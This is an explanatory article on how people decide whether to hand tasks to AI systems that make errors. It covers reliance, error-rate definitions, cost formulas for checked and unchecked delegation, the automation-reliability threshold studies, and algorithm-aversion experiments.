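# How Users Decide Whether to Delegate to an AI That Makes Errors

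## What does a user decide when handing work to an AI that can be wrong?

Delegating to artificial intelligence (AI) means giving an AI system a task to carry out before seeing what it produces. The user saves the effort of doing the task but accepts some risk that the result is wrong. Engineers and psychologists were writing about this trade-off when the machines ran chemical plants and flew aircraft. Economists and computer scientists now study it too, because AI systems have moved from giving advice to doing the work.

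A software developer who wants to rename a function everywhere it occurs in a large program can make the changes herself or give the job to a coding agent. A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to read files, edit them and run commands on her computer. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI company Anthropic, its coding agent Claude Code asks by default for approval before it runs a command or modifies a file. Users can also switch off all approval prompts, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations.

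The developer can do the job by hand, delegate it and check the work, or delegate it without checking. She can check by reading each approval prompt, or by going through the changed files afterwards and running tests. If she doesn't check, she learns of a mistake only if something breaks. Her settings don't determine which of these she is doing, because a developer who clicks "approve" without reading has in effect stopped checking. Anthropic describes "approval fatigue", in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. The developer also makes mistakes when she works by hand, so the comparison has to include her own errors.

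### Delegation and reliance

Once the agent has finished, the developer must also decide whether to keep its changes or throw them away. Acting on what an AI has produced or advised is called reliance. When deciding whether to delegate, a person has only her expectations about the agent and the task, but when deciding whether to rely, she can also see the output and reject a result that looks odd. In many experiments on advice, she has already worked out her own answer by then, so the AI can improve her accuracy but can no longer save her the work.

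People may therefore treat the same AI differently when they weigh its advice and when they decide whether to delegate to it. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) studied both situations in *Algorithm appreciation*. In one experiment people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds, and could then revise their guess. They moved 45% of the way towards the estimate when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm, and 30% when it was labelled as coming from other people. In another experiment participants chose whose forecast would determine their bonus before they had made a forecast or seen the facts behind it. When the alternative was another participant's forecast, 88% chose the algorithm, but only 66% did when the alternative was their own. Delegation always involves this second comparison, with one's own judgment. Logg and her colleagues also point to evidence that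 people stay attached to an intuition even when they recognise that another answer is more likely to be correct, so someone might endorse an adviser and still not act on the advice.

Whether users keep control also affects their decision. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025), participants played firms that set prices against a rival. One group of 100 could hand all pricing to an algorithm for a whole game. Another 100 could take the algorithm's prices as recommendations and override them in any round. On average, 53% adopted the algorithm when adoption was binding and 82% when they could override it. The gap probably overstates how much participants disliked delegation itself, because they gave up nothing by receiving recommendations, while binding adoption meant giving up any pricing strategy of their own.

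Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, found a gap of similar size in a very different setting. Their 121 participants read replies from three AI advisers to everyday moral dilemmas, then said which adviser, if any, they would use for new tasks. They chose none in 12% of choices about which adviser to consult and in 38% of choices about which to let act for them. The tasks were hypothetical, so nobody bore the consequences of a bad choice.

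Researchers do not use separate terms for the two decisions. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) use "delegation" for accepting an AI's answer instead of acting independently, which is reliance in the sense given above. Loose terms may explain some of the field's apparent contradictions. People seem to shun algorithms in some studies ("algorithm aversion") and to prefer them in others ("algorithm appreciation"). In *An integrative perspective on algorithm aversion and appreciation in decision-making*, Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl write that researchers do not agree on what these two constructs mean or how to measure them.

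### Four error rates

Both decisions depend on how often the AI is wrong, which can mean any of four quantities. Suppose the developer gives her agent 200 tasks over several months.

| Quantity | Meaning | The developer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Real error rate | Share of tasks that the AI gets wrong | 20 of 200, or 10% |
| Stated error rate | Rate that the supplier or an experimenter tells the user | 4% |
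| Observed error rate | Share of errors in the cases the user has seen and been able to judge | 3 of 50, or 6% |
| Believed error rate | Rate the user expects when choosing | 15% |

These error rates can differ without anyone having lied. The supplier measured its 4% on test tasks that were easier than hers. She looked closely at only 50 results, mostly in parts of the program she knew well, where the agent also did better. The other 17 errors are in the 150 results she never judged. One of the three errors she found wiped out a week of test data, and since then she has expected errors more often than her own records justify. She chooses how to work based on the 15% she expects, but the consequences depend on the actual rate of 10%.

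An experimenter can set some of these quantities but must ask participants about others. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, set the observed error rate at 10%, 30% or 50% by showing each participant ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which exactly one, three or five failed. To learn the believed rate, an experimenter has to ask. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an AI assistant predicted whether a person was under or over 21. After 160 rounds, participants moved a slider between "0% of the time" and "100% of the time" to say how often the assistant had been right. They earned nothing extra for an accurate answer, which is some reason for caution about their answers.

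The detection rate is the share of the AI's errors that a user catches. The developer caught 3 of 20, or 15%. This rate depends on both how many results she opened and how carefully she read them, so someone who skimmed all 200 could have the same rate as someone who studied a few dozen. She accepted the other 17 faulty results, which is overreliance, or accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. Rejecting correct changes because they looked unfamiliar would have been underreliance.

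Both terms compare a decision with the truth, which the user usually did not know at the time. Seventeen cases of overreliance therefore do not prove that the developer chose badly. If checking the remaining 150 results would have taken more effort than avoiding the 17 errors was worth, leaving those results unchecked was the better choice.

### From control rooms to general-purpose agents

The concern that people are poor at checking good machines is much older than coding agents. In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, wrote about process plants and flight decks where designers had automated what they could and left the operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed. She argued that automation makes both jobs harder. Manual skill fades without practice, so an operator who has spent years watching may take over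 as a near-beginner when something unusual has already gone wrong. She also cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention on a source of information for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. The classic remedy is to require the operator to keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

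Even an operator who stays alert has to judge whether the computer is doing its job properly, although the plant uses it because it does the job better. He cannot follow its calculations as fast as it makes them, so he can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge argued that if the computer was introduced because human judgment fell short, the operator has no basis for making that judgment. She called this "an impossible task". A developer who reviews a long change that an agent wrote in minutes is in a similar position, though she can usually take her time and run tests.

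The operators Bainbridge described also had the three choices, and did not always choose as the designers wished. At one automated plant she knew of, night-shift operators switched off the automatic control and ran the process themselves unless a manager was there. She also reported a study in which performance was worse with computer assistance, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

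In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined four terms for such cases. "Use" is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. "Misuse" is overreliance on automation, which can lead to failures of monitoring. "Disuse" is neglect or underuse of automation, and false alarms commonly cause it. They traced many false alarms to designers who ignored how rare the fault was. If a fault is present in one of every 1,000 inspections, and an alarm never misses it but also sounds in 1% of the healthy cases, operators will hear about ten false alarms for every true one and may well start to ignore them all. "Abuse" is the automation of a function by designers and managers without due regard for the people who must work with it, which leaves the operator with whatever tasks remain.

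Disuse is broader than underreliance because it includes the developer who never gives the agent a task it would have done well, and so never has an output to reject. The chapter *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) treats this earlier choice between automation and manual control as a separate decision. The reasons it gives for bad choices include people not realising that both options are open to them and misjudging how useful each one is.

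An operator could learn over the years how well an autopilot or a plant controller did its narrow job. A general-purpose agent may correct a letter, plan a journey and alter a database in one afternoon, with a different error rate for each. Biswas and colleagues point out that gradually learning about one system on one task is therefore no longer enough. In their experiment, 240 people worked with the same simulated AI on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, and they carried expectations from one task to the next. When a participant's estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 percentage points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Some carry-over is sensible when a person knows nothing else about the new task, but it misleads when the agent's skills are uneven. Anthis and colleagues describe today's systems as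 having a "jagged frontier", meaning that they fail at some tasks people find easy and succeed at others people find hard.

The harm a mistake does and the effort needed to find it also vary between tasks, even within a single afternoon. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) count verifiability and reversibility among the features that should govern delegation. Software can check a formal proof with little effort, whereas checking open-ended research takes expensive human labour. A user can discard a drafted email but cannot recall one that the agent has sent. The researchers also hold that delegation transfers authority and responsibility along with the work, which hardly arises when an AI only offers advice. A user of such an agent therefore has to decide whether to trust it with each kind of task, rather than decide once for all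 of them.

### How researchers measure the choice

Most of the older experiments with algorithms record acceptance of advice. The simplest version counts how often people adopt the AI's answer. A finer one is weight on advice, the measure behind the 45% and 30% in the photograph experiment:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 143 pounds, sees advice of 163 and settles on 153 has a weight on advice of 50%. The measure picks up small shifts that a yes-or-no answer would miss. But it requires a first estimate, so participants have already done the task themselves and can't save the effort that makes delegation attractive. It also can't show whether moving towards the advice was wise unless the researcher knows how good the advice was.

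Delegation counts come closer to the developer's situation. Researchers offer the AI before it has produced any output and count who accepts, as Normann and colleagues did with their pricing algorithm. The count does not show how close each person came to choosing differently. People can also refuse for reasons other than distrust. A player who refuses the pricing algorithm may think it accurate but want to undercut the rival. When adoption is binding, as it was for half of those offered the algorithm, participants cannot delegate and then check the work.

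Willingness to pay measures the strength of the preference in money. Anthis and colleagues let participants bid for the chance to use the AI tool on a task that paid $0.50 if the tool succeeded. The computer then drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. The bid determines whether a person buys but not how much she pays, so she has no reason to bid more or less than the chance is worth to her. A person who is indifferent to risk and thinks the tool will succeed 60% of the time should bid $0.30.

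Participants who had seen one failure in ten bid $0.27 on average, which on the same reasoning implies an expected success rate of only 54%. They may have believed what they had seen but bid low because they doubted the instructions they had to write for the tool, or because they disliked gambling. The study also did not let them earn the reward by drawing the diagram by hand, or pay for a check.

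Usage logs record what people do with real work at stake. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models, a scale no laboratory study approaches. It measured, among other things, how often users of Claude Code let every action through automatically and how often they interrupted the agent. These measures don't show whether users checked the work. A developer who approves every action automatically may still read every changed line afterwards in another program, and Anthropic acknowledges that people can review work later, where it cannot observe them. The logs also don't show what error rate users believed the agent had. Automatic approval could become more common because users trust the agent more, because they are adjusting a cautious default setting to their taste, or because they are tired of clicking.

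## At what error rate does delegation pay?

Working by hand, delegating without a check and delegating with a check each have an expected cost, which is the average cost per task over many similar tasks. Let C be the cost of doing the task by hand, L the loss from an error that nobody catches, and k the cost of checking one result. The AI's error rate is p. The detection rate, d, here covers only the results that the user checks. Suppose for now that she makes no errors herself, that handing the task over takes no time, and that she redoes by hand whatever she finds to be wrong. The expected costs are then:

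- by hand: C
- delegated, unchecked: pL
- delegated, checked: k + pdC + p(1 − d)L

In the last line, she checks the AI's work on every task. She finds an error in a share pd of the tasks and does those herself, and she misses an error in a share p(1 − d) and suffers the loss.

Before AI agents existed, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) reasoned this way in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, using expected values to decide whether a person or a machine should watch for failures. Their criterion depends on how often failures occur, how often the person and the machine each miss failures and raise false alarms, and the harms and benefits of wrong and right decisions. The three formulas above treat all errors as equally harmful but add the option of checking.

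### A worked example

Suppose the developer from the earlier example needs 30 minutes to rename the function by hand. If the agent gets it wrong and she doesn't notice, finding and repairing the damage later takes 300 minutes. A review takes 10 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and when she catches one, she does the rename by hand. Without a review, each percentage point of error adds 3 minutes to the expected time. With a review, the expected time starts at 10 minutes and rises by only 0.84 minutes per percentage point.

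| AI's error rate | By hand | Unchecked | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 min | 3 min | 10.8 min |
| 4% | 30 min | 12 min | 13.4 min |
| 10% | 30 min | 30 min | 18.4 min |
| 20% | 30 min | 60 min | 26.8 min |
| 30% | 30 min | 90 min | 35.2 min |

Two break-even error rates separate the three choices. Checked delegation becomes cheaper than unchecked delegation at

p = k ÷ (d(L − C)) = 10 ÷ (0.8 × 270) ≈ 4.6%

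and manual work becomes cheaper than checked delegation at

p = (C − k) ÷ (dC + (1 − d)L) = 20 ÷ 84 ≈ 23.8%.

So she should delegate without checking if the error rate is below about 4.6%, delegate and check if it is between there and about 23.8%, and do the job herself if it is higher. Her agent's real error rate was 10%, so checking was the best choice. A mistaken belief about the error rate does harm only if it changes the user's choice. She believed the rate was 15%, which leads to the same choice, but the supplier's figure of 4% would have led her to skip the check, adding 11.6 minutes per task.

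The limits move a long way when the other quantities change.

| Case | Unchecked is best | Checked is best | By hand is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 300, k = 10, d = 0.8 | below 4.6% | 4.6% to 23.8% | above 23.8% |
| L = 3,000, k = 10, d = 0.8 | below 0.42% | 0.42% to 3.2% | above 3.2% |
| L = 300, k = 2, d = 0.8 | below 0.9% | 0.9% to 33.3% | above 33.3% |
| L = 300, k = 10, d = 1 | below 3.7% | 3.7% to 66.7% | above 66.7% |
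| L = 300, k = 10, d = 0.136 | below 10% | never | above 10% |

An agent that is right 96% of the time isn't worth using for this job, even with a careful review, if an uncaught error wastes 3,000 minutes, as it might when the change reaches paying customers. If the review catches every error, the developer saves time even with an agent that fails more often than it succeeds, because a failure adds only the ten minutes of review to the work she would have done anyway.

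The last row shows what happens when checking works badly. At a detection rate of 13.6%, which the evidence on rare errors makes realistic, checking beats unchecked delegation only at error rates above 27%, and beats manual work only below 7.6%. No error rate satisfies both conditions. In general, checking is the best choice at some error rate only if

d > k ÷ (C(1 − C/L)).

The developer must catch at least 37% of errors for checking to be worthwhile. When the loss is large compared with the work, d must exceed roughly k/C, so a check that takes a third as long as the task must catch more than a third of the errors. A user who catches 13.6% would have to finish each check in under four minutes.

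Most of the simplifying assumptions are easy to relax. If the developer herself gets 5% of such jobs wrong, doing one by hand takes her an average of 30 minutes plus 5% of 300, or 45 minutes. Using 45 instead of 30 raises the upper limit from 23.8% to about 36% and barely changes the lower one. If she needs five minutes to write instructions for the agent, the upper limit falls to about 18%. Her own error rate and the time she spends on instructions therefore mainly affect whether she should delegate, and hardly affect whether she should check. The formulas also assume that she cares only about the average time. Someone who could not absorb a loss of 3,000 minutes would have reason to check or refuse to delegate at lower error rates than these.

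She may also be able to tell risky tasks from safe ones. Suppose the 10% error rate is the average for two equally common kinds of task, with rates of 2% and 18%. Her average time per task is 18.4 minutes if she checks everything and 15.6 if she checks only the riskier kind. Knowing where the agent tends to fail saves her nearly three minutes a task, though the overall error rate is the same.

### How much checking is enough?

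Users can choose how thoroughly to review an output, so k and d are partly up to them. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model this choice in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. In their model, a worker chooses how likely she is to delegate a task and how much effort to put into checking the output. More effort catches more errors, but with diminishing returns, because she finds the obvious mistakes first and may have to work out the answer again to find the deeper ones. One of the curves they use for the detection rate is 1 − e^(−αs), where s is her effort and α is her skill at finding the AI's errors.

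The worker should keep checking until another minute saves less than a minute of expected loss. Setting α so that ten minutes of review catches 80% of errors fits this curve to the developer's figures. Her best checking time then depends on the agent's error rate as follows.

| AI's error rate | Best checking time | Detection rate | Uncaught errors per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1 min | 77% | 2.3 |
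| 5% | 4.8 min | 54% | 2.3 |
| 3% | 1.6 min | 23% | 2.3 |
| 2% | none | 0% | 2.0 |

As the agent's error rate falls from 10% to 3%, the number of errors the user misses doesn't change. The whole benefit to her is the time she saves. The number of missed errors stays exactly constant because of the curve assumed here. With the other curve that Huang and colleagues use, halving the agent's error rate reduces uncaught errors by only about 29%. A user who checks a better system less carefully may therefore be acting sensibly, and is complacent only if she checks less than the remaining errors warrant.

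### Sudden switches

Huang and colleagues prove that the best policy in their model is always to do every task by hand, delegate every task unchecked, or delegate every task and check each one with a fixed amount of effort. The worker never gains by mixing manual work and delegation, because her expected cost changes linearly with the share of tasks she delegates. If delegating one task lowers that cost, delegating all of them lowers it the most.

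A small difference in how many errors a user catches can therefore produce a large difference in how much she delegates. Suppose an agent is wrong 20% of the time, a review takes ten minutes, and the developer's other figures are as before. If she catches 73% of errors, checked delegation takes an average of 30.6 minutes and she should work by hand. If she catches 75%, it takes 29.5 minutes and she should hand over everything. Her average time hardly differs between the two cases.

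The move from unchecked to checked delegation is more gradual, since a worker can begin with a very short check and lengthen it. Huang and colleagues also show that the shift from manual work to delegation becomes gradual if each additional bit of delegation burdens the worker more than the last. In practice, a worker who crosses the limit for one kind of task may stay well short of it for another. The model is therefore better evidence for abrupt changes within one type of work than for people handing over their whole job at once.

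### When the employer bears more of the loss

So far, the person deciding whether to delegate has also borne the full loss from any error. Huang and colleagues focus mainly on employees, who do the checking themselves but pass part of that loss on to their employer. Suppose a developer loses 300 minutes to an uncaught error, while her employer loses the equivalent of 600 and values her time as she does. She will start checking at an error rate of 4.6%, but her employer would like her to start at 2.2%. She will delegate up to an error rate of 23.8%, but her employer would prefer manual work above about 14%. She can therefore check too little from her employer's point of view without being biased or holding a false belief.

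Because of this misalignment, a slight improvement in the developer's checking can leave her employer worse off. In the example with the 20% error rate, she delegates once she can catch 75% of errors. The employer's expected cost per task then rises from 30 minutes to 44.5, because the errors she misses are twice as expensive for the firm as for her. The employer's loss disappears only when she gets much better at catching errors.

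A better AI can have the same effect. Suppose a colleague catches so few errors that checking is never worth his time, so he either does the task by hand or delegates it without checking. He delegates only if the error rate is below 10%. When the agent is wrong 12% of the time, he does the task himself, which takes 30 minutes. When a new version lowers the rate to 8%, he delegates, and the employer's expected loss of time rises from 30 minutes to 48. Huang and colleagues find this pattern among workers who are poor at verification, whereas workers who are good at it become more valuable to the institution when AI arrives. They argue that the ability to find errors then matters more to an employer than speed at the work itself.

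In an extension of the model, workers who overestimate the AI's accuracy delegate more, and output deteriorates for a wider range of workers. Workers who underestimate it do more of the work manually, which reduces both the gains and the losses from delegation. If the institution can observe whether workers check the AI's output, paying them to check extends the range in which they delegate with a check.

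These results describe an idealised worker, and the paper applies its model to real data only once. The data are chest X-ray diagnoses that clinicians made alone and with an AI. For one clinician and 38 cases, Huang and colleagues counted a diagnosis as correct if it matched the experts on all 14 conditions. By that standard, the clinician alone was right in 44.7% of cases, the AI alone in 36.8%, and the clinician with the AI in 39.5%. Using the AI cut the time per case by about a third. From these figures they infer that the clinician caught 9.3% of the AI's errors and that working alone was the better choice. But the gap between 36.8% and 39.5% is only one case out of 38, and the inference also requires that the clinician never replaced a correct AI diagnosis with a wrong one. Huang and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration of how to connect data to the model and do not claim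 that it confirms the model's predictions.

### The 70% threshold

Human factors researchers have studied this question experimentally, and the best-known figure comes from *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (2007). In it, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon collected experiments on systems that examine raw data and warn an operator of, say, a fault or an approaching aircraft, to find out how reliable such a system must be before people do better with it than without it.

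Wickens and Dixon used only experiments that compared an imperfect aid with no aid. The operator had to have access to all the raw data behind the aid's judgment and know, from training or from being told, that the aid made mistakes. This left 35 comparisons, from 20 studies by their count and 16 by the count of researchers who later reviewed the set for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Wickens and Dixon scored each comparison 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few comparisons, from experiments with several levels of reliability, received 2 or −2. A straight line fitted to the scores crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%. Below 70% reliability, or at error rates above 30%, the aid was more likely to do harm than good.

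Reliability also affected performance more strongly when the workload was high. An operator with time to spare can check the aid's warnings against the raw data and correct some of its mistakes, but a busy one has to depend on the aid to keep up with other tasks. In the cost formulas, a minute of checking therefore counts for more when another task is waiting.

The FAA researchers repeated the analysis because they needed a standard for a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft. In *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) replaced Wickens and Dixon's scores with effect sizes, which measure how large a difference is relative to the variation in the data. Unlike scores based on statistical significance, effect sizes don't depend heavily on the number of participants. The researchers dropped seven of the studies, mostly because they had no suitable comparison with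 unaided work, and added three, leaving 34 comparisons from 12 studies.

Rein and colleagues' line crossed zero at 65% reliability, close to the original figure. But the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%, and reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in effect sizes. In one visual search experiment, people did far better with an aid that was right 67% of the time than without one. In a drone-flying simulation, people did slightly worse with an aid that was right 80% of the time, but not significantly. Rein and colleagues point out that only two of the 12 studies had any negative effects, and that both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Without those two studies, the data contain no crossover. The studies therefore provide fairly good evidence that people do better with more reliable aids, but little evidence for a particular limit.

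Reliability in these studies is the share of cases that the system classifies correctly, and the FAA work showed how much it depends on which cases the researchers count. Most pairs of aircraft are never in danger. The conflict predictor's reliability was above the interval when the researchers counted many of these pairs as correct because the tool gave no alert, and below it when they left all such pairs out. A reliability figure for a system that looks for rare problems therefore means little unless the supplier also says how it counted the cases where nothing happened.

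### Later estimates

*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a University of Michigan dissertation, combined 22 studies in which people used an imperfect warning system while doing a second task. It examined what operators did with the system's advice, not whether they performed better. As alarms became more trustworthy, operators followed them more often without looking at the raw data and verified them less often. Following the system blindly was more common than checking it when trustworthiness was above about 70% for alarms and about 60% for silences.

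Schuler notes that these figures are close to the limit found by Wickens and Dixon, and suggests that operators check when they should. The agreement may be a coincidence. Wickens and Dixon's 70% is the accuracy across all of a system's judgments at which people do as well without it, whereas Schuler's 70% is the share of true alarms at which people stop verifying most alarms. The cost formulas don't imply that these limits should coincide, since the first concerns whether to use the system at all and the second whether to check it. The data on checking alarms came from only three of the studies, and the data on checking silences from only two.

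*Effects of System Reliability on Workload and Performance in Image Recognition Tasks* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023), a more recent experiment, found a lower threshold for performance. It asked 36 students to say whether a pictured vehicle was a passenger vehicle or another kind, such as a military one, first without help and then with a system that was right 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. The students knew the system's reliability each time and could see the picture themselves. The students' accuracy stayed between 95% and 97%, so the system could affect only their time and perceived workload. They took an average of 32.8 seconds without help, 33.0 with the 50% system, 31.3 with the 70% system and 27.1 with the 90% system. Straight lines fitted to the results suggest that the system would have no effect on time at 54% reliability and no effect on perceived workload at 57%.

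A limit of about 55% is close to the lowest one could expect here, because with two possible answers, a system that is right half the time provides no information. The result therefore implies that almost any informative aid helped a little, though only the 90% condition differed significantly from working alone. Two features of the design may also have made the aid look more helpful than it was. Everyone did the unaided round first, so they had had some practice by the time they used the aid. The system also labelled every picture as a passenger vehicle, so at 90% reliability, nine in ten pictures did show one. Someone who ignored the system would still have pressed the same key most of the time, which is probably quicker. Xu and colleagues suggest that their figure may differ from the older 70% because the studies differed in the type of task, the number of tasks and the definition of reliability.

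### False alarms and misses

Two systems with the same error rate can differ in how they fail. A warning system can sound when nothing is wrong (a false alarm) or stay silent when something is (a miss). Sheridan and Parasuraman's criterion distinguishes the two. Suppose, as in the earlier false-alarm example, that a fault occurs in one of every 1,000 inspections. An inspector misses 20% of faults and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of healthy cases, while a machine misses 1% of faults and raises a false alarm in 1% of healthy cases. A false alarm wastes 10 minutes. If a missed fault wastes 1,000 minutes, the expected time lost per inspection is 0.21 minutes with the inspector and 0.11 with the machine. If a missed fault wastes only 100 minutes, the expected loss is 0.03 minutes with the inspector and 0.10 with the machine, so the inspector is the better choice.

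That calculation leaves out how people react to the two kinds of error. Researchers on alarms use "compliance" for acting on an alarm and "reliance" for trusting that nothing is wrong when there is no alarm (a narrower sense than the one used so far). In principle, false alarms should weaken only compliance, and misses only reliance. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students, who kept a drifting target in place with a joystick while watching a gauge for faults. Some had no aid, some had a perfect one, and the others had one that was right in 60% of 80 trials. The imperfect aid's 32 errors were all false alarms for one group and all misses for another.

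False alarms harmed performance more than misses did. Participants took an average of 1.91 seconds to respond to a fault with the aid that gave false alarms, 0.88 seconds with the aid that missed faults, and 0.82 seconds with no aid. False alarms also made participants worse at telling faults from normal readings. Participants whose aid missed faults did not differ significantly in speed or accuracy on the gauge from those with no aid. False alarms also hurt performance on the joystick task while the alarm was silent, so participants had stopped trusting the aid when it was silent, even though it never missed a fault. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are more noticeable than misses and may persuade people that the whole system is unreliable.

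Each group had only about eight people, and the false-alarm condition was extreme, with an alarm in 72 of the 80 trials. Only 56% of those alarms were correct, whereas every alarm from the miss-prone aid was correct. The published version of this experiment is one of the two studies that account for all the negative effects in the analysis by Rein and colleagues, so part of the evidence for the 65% limit comes from people struggling with an aid that raised an alarm in almost every trial.

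Other experiments, by contrast, suggest that misses matter more than false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, had student pilots do a tracking task while an alert warned them of other aircraft. One version made equal numbers of false alarms and misses, and another made four false alarms for every miss. The pilots complied less with the second version, but judged conflicts more accurately and tracked better. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that a higher rate of false alarms can be justified because of the harm misses can do. A study by Gérard and Manzey that Schuler describes also found people more sensitive to misses. Blind compliance dropped by about a quarter when the share of true alarms fell from 90% to 70%, but trust in silence dropped by the same amount when the share of correct silences fell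 only from 98% to 93%.

These results are easier to reconcile if false alarms do more harm when they interrupt more. The gauge in the Dixon experiment was deliberately hard to read, and each alarm prompted a difficult calculation. In the cockpit study, the pilots could see the other aircraft on a map with a ring marking the protected distance. Checking an alarm was probably easier there, though neither experiment varied the difficulty of checking on its own.

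The same distinction applies when a user checks an AI's work. The formulas assume that she never rejects a correct result. If the developer wrongly redoes one in ten correct results, at 30 minutes each, the range of error rates in which checking is the best choice shrinks from 4.6%–23.8% to 5.9%–21%. A more suspicious reviewer may catch more errors and still be worse off, because she also redoes more correct work.

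### What the 70% figure can't settle

The result of Wickens and Dixon describes the joint performance of a person and a machine. The participants had the raw data in front of them and kept doing the task, or at least supervising it, with the aid switched on. The result doesn't describe what happens when the person hands over the task and turns to something else, so it doesn't support a rule that an AI is worth using once it is right 70% of the time. The comparison also didn't include the developer's three options, and nobody weighed the time saved by skipping the task against the loss from an error.

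Expected cost also doesn't predict the harm from aids below 70% reliability, because a person who can see the raw data could ignore a bad aid and do as well as before. But people don't entirely ignore bad aids. Wickens and Colcombe note that operators may keep depending on an aid that is less than about 75% reliable, even when they would do better to ignore it, and Xu and colleagues suspect that their participants couldn't completely disregard the 50% system. The limit thus reflects how aids distract and mislead people, and it will vary with how insistent the aid is and how busy they are.

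The break-even error rate can be almost anything, depending on L, k and d. If an agent is right 70% of the time and the developer's review takes ten minutes and catches every error, delegating takes her 19 minutes on average, compared with 30 by hand. If the ten-minute review catches only 80% of errors and she loses 3,000 minutes to each uncaught one, delegating to the same agent takes more than three hours per task on average. In that case, the agent would have to be right almost 97% of the time for delegation to be worthwhile, and more than 99.5% of the time before she could stop checking.

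## How much less do people use an AI after seeing it make errors?

People use an AI less after watching it fail, but the drop can be surprisingly small. In the bidding experiment described earlier, Anthis and colleagues showed 577 adults in the United States an AI tool that failed at one, three or five of ten diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where a success paid $0.50. To keep them engaged, the researchers also paid them $0.10 for each of the ten outcomes they predicted correctly.

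In this bidding procedure, called the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, people do best by bidding exactly what they think the chance is worth. Participants did not see their results until the end, so results on earlier diagrams could not affect their bids on later ones.

| Failures in ten attempts | Average bid | Bid of a risk-neutral buyer who expects the same error rate | Average bid as a share of that benchmark |
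|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 | 60% |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 | 69% |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 | 84% |

Between one failure and five, the benchmark fell by 20 cents, but actual bids fell by only 6 cents. Participants in every group bid below the benchmark, and the gap was largest when the tool worked well. If a company cut its tool's error rate from 50% to 10%, the benchmark buyer would pay 80% more, but these participants would pay only 29% more. The bids showed low "resolution", the term Lee and See use in *Trust in automation*, a review of research on older machines, for how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability.

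### Were the bids unreasonable?

Risk aversion could explain why the bids were low, but it can't easily explain why they fell so little. The outcome of using the tool is less certain when it works half the time than when it works nine times in ten. Risk aversion should therefore lower bids more after five failures than after one, making them fall faster than the benchmark.

Two other explanations fit better. One is that participants doubt their own prompts, as mentioned earlier. A participant who expects one in four of her prompts to be inadequate gains less from a more accurate tool. The other is that ten attempts are a small sample, so participants also rely on what they already believed about how well AI works. Suppose she expected a 60% success rate beforehand and gives that expectation the weight of 15 attempts. After seeing one, three or five failures in ten, she should expect success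 rates of 72%, 64% and 56%. If she also expects one in four of her prompts to be inadequate, these rates fall to 54%, 48% and 42%, and she should bid $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21.

Those are exactly the average bids. The experiment can't show that participants reasoned this way, and other assumptions would also fit. But the weak response to errors doesn't by itself show that people were careless with the evidence.

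Participants bid an average of $0.23 after failures on simple diagrams and $0.25 after failures on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on simple diagrams to discourage people more, because a tool that fails at easy things seems unpredictable. The effect they expected may still hold for participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI. After five failures on simple diagrams, these participants bid about nine cents less than those who followed the subject closely, though this finding comes from an unplanned exploratory analysis.

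Participants could not earn the reward by hand, but a developer who turns down a coding agent does the job herself, so she compares the agent's work with her own. If the two seem about equally good, thinking slightly less of the agent can lead her to stop using it.

### Abandoning a better forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five classic studies, with 2,367 participants in all, of whether people use an algorithm less after seeing it make errors. In the first, 361 people used business students' application data to forecast each student's percentile in the class. One group made 15 practice forecasts and then saw the true results. A second saw a statistical model's forecasts and the true results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's forecasts or their own on ten more students, at $1 for each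 forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

People who had seen the model's results chose it less often than people who had not. This was also true when participants ranked US states by their number of airline passengers, a task on which people made nearly twice as much error as the model, and when the alternative to the model was another participant's forecasts. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both the model's and the human's results saw the model do better. In three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, even these people chose the model significantly less often than people who had not seen its results.

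The size of the effect varied. In the largest study, Dietvorst and colleagues looked separately at participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to make perfect forecasts. In this group, 63% bet on the model if they had not seen it perform, compared with 55% if they had.

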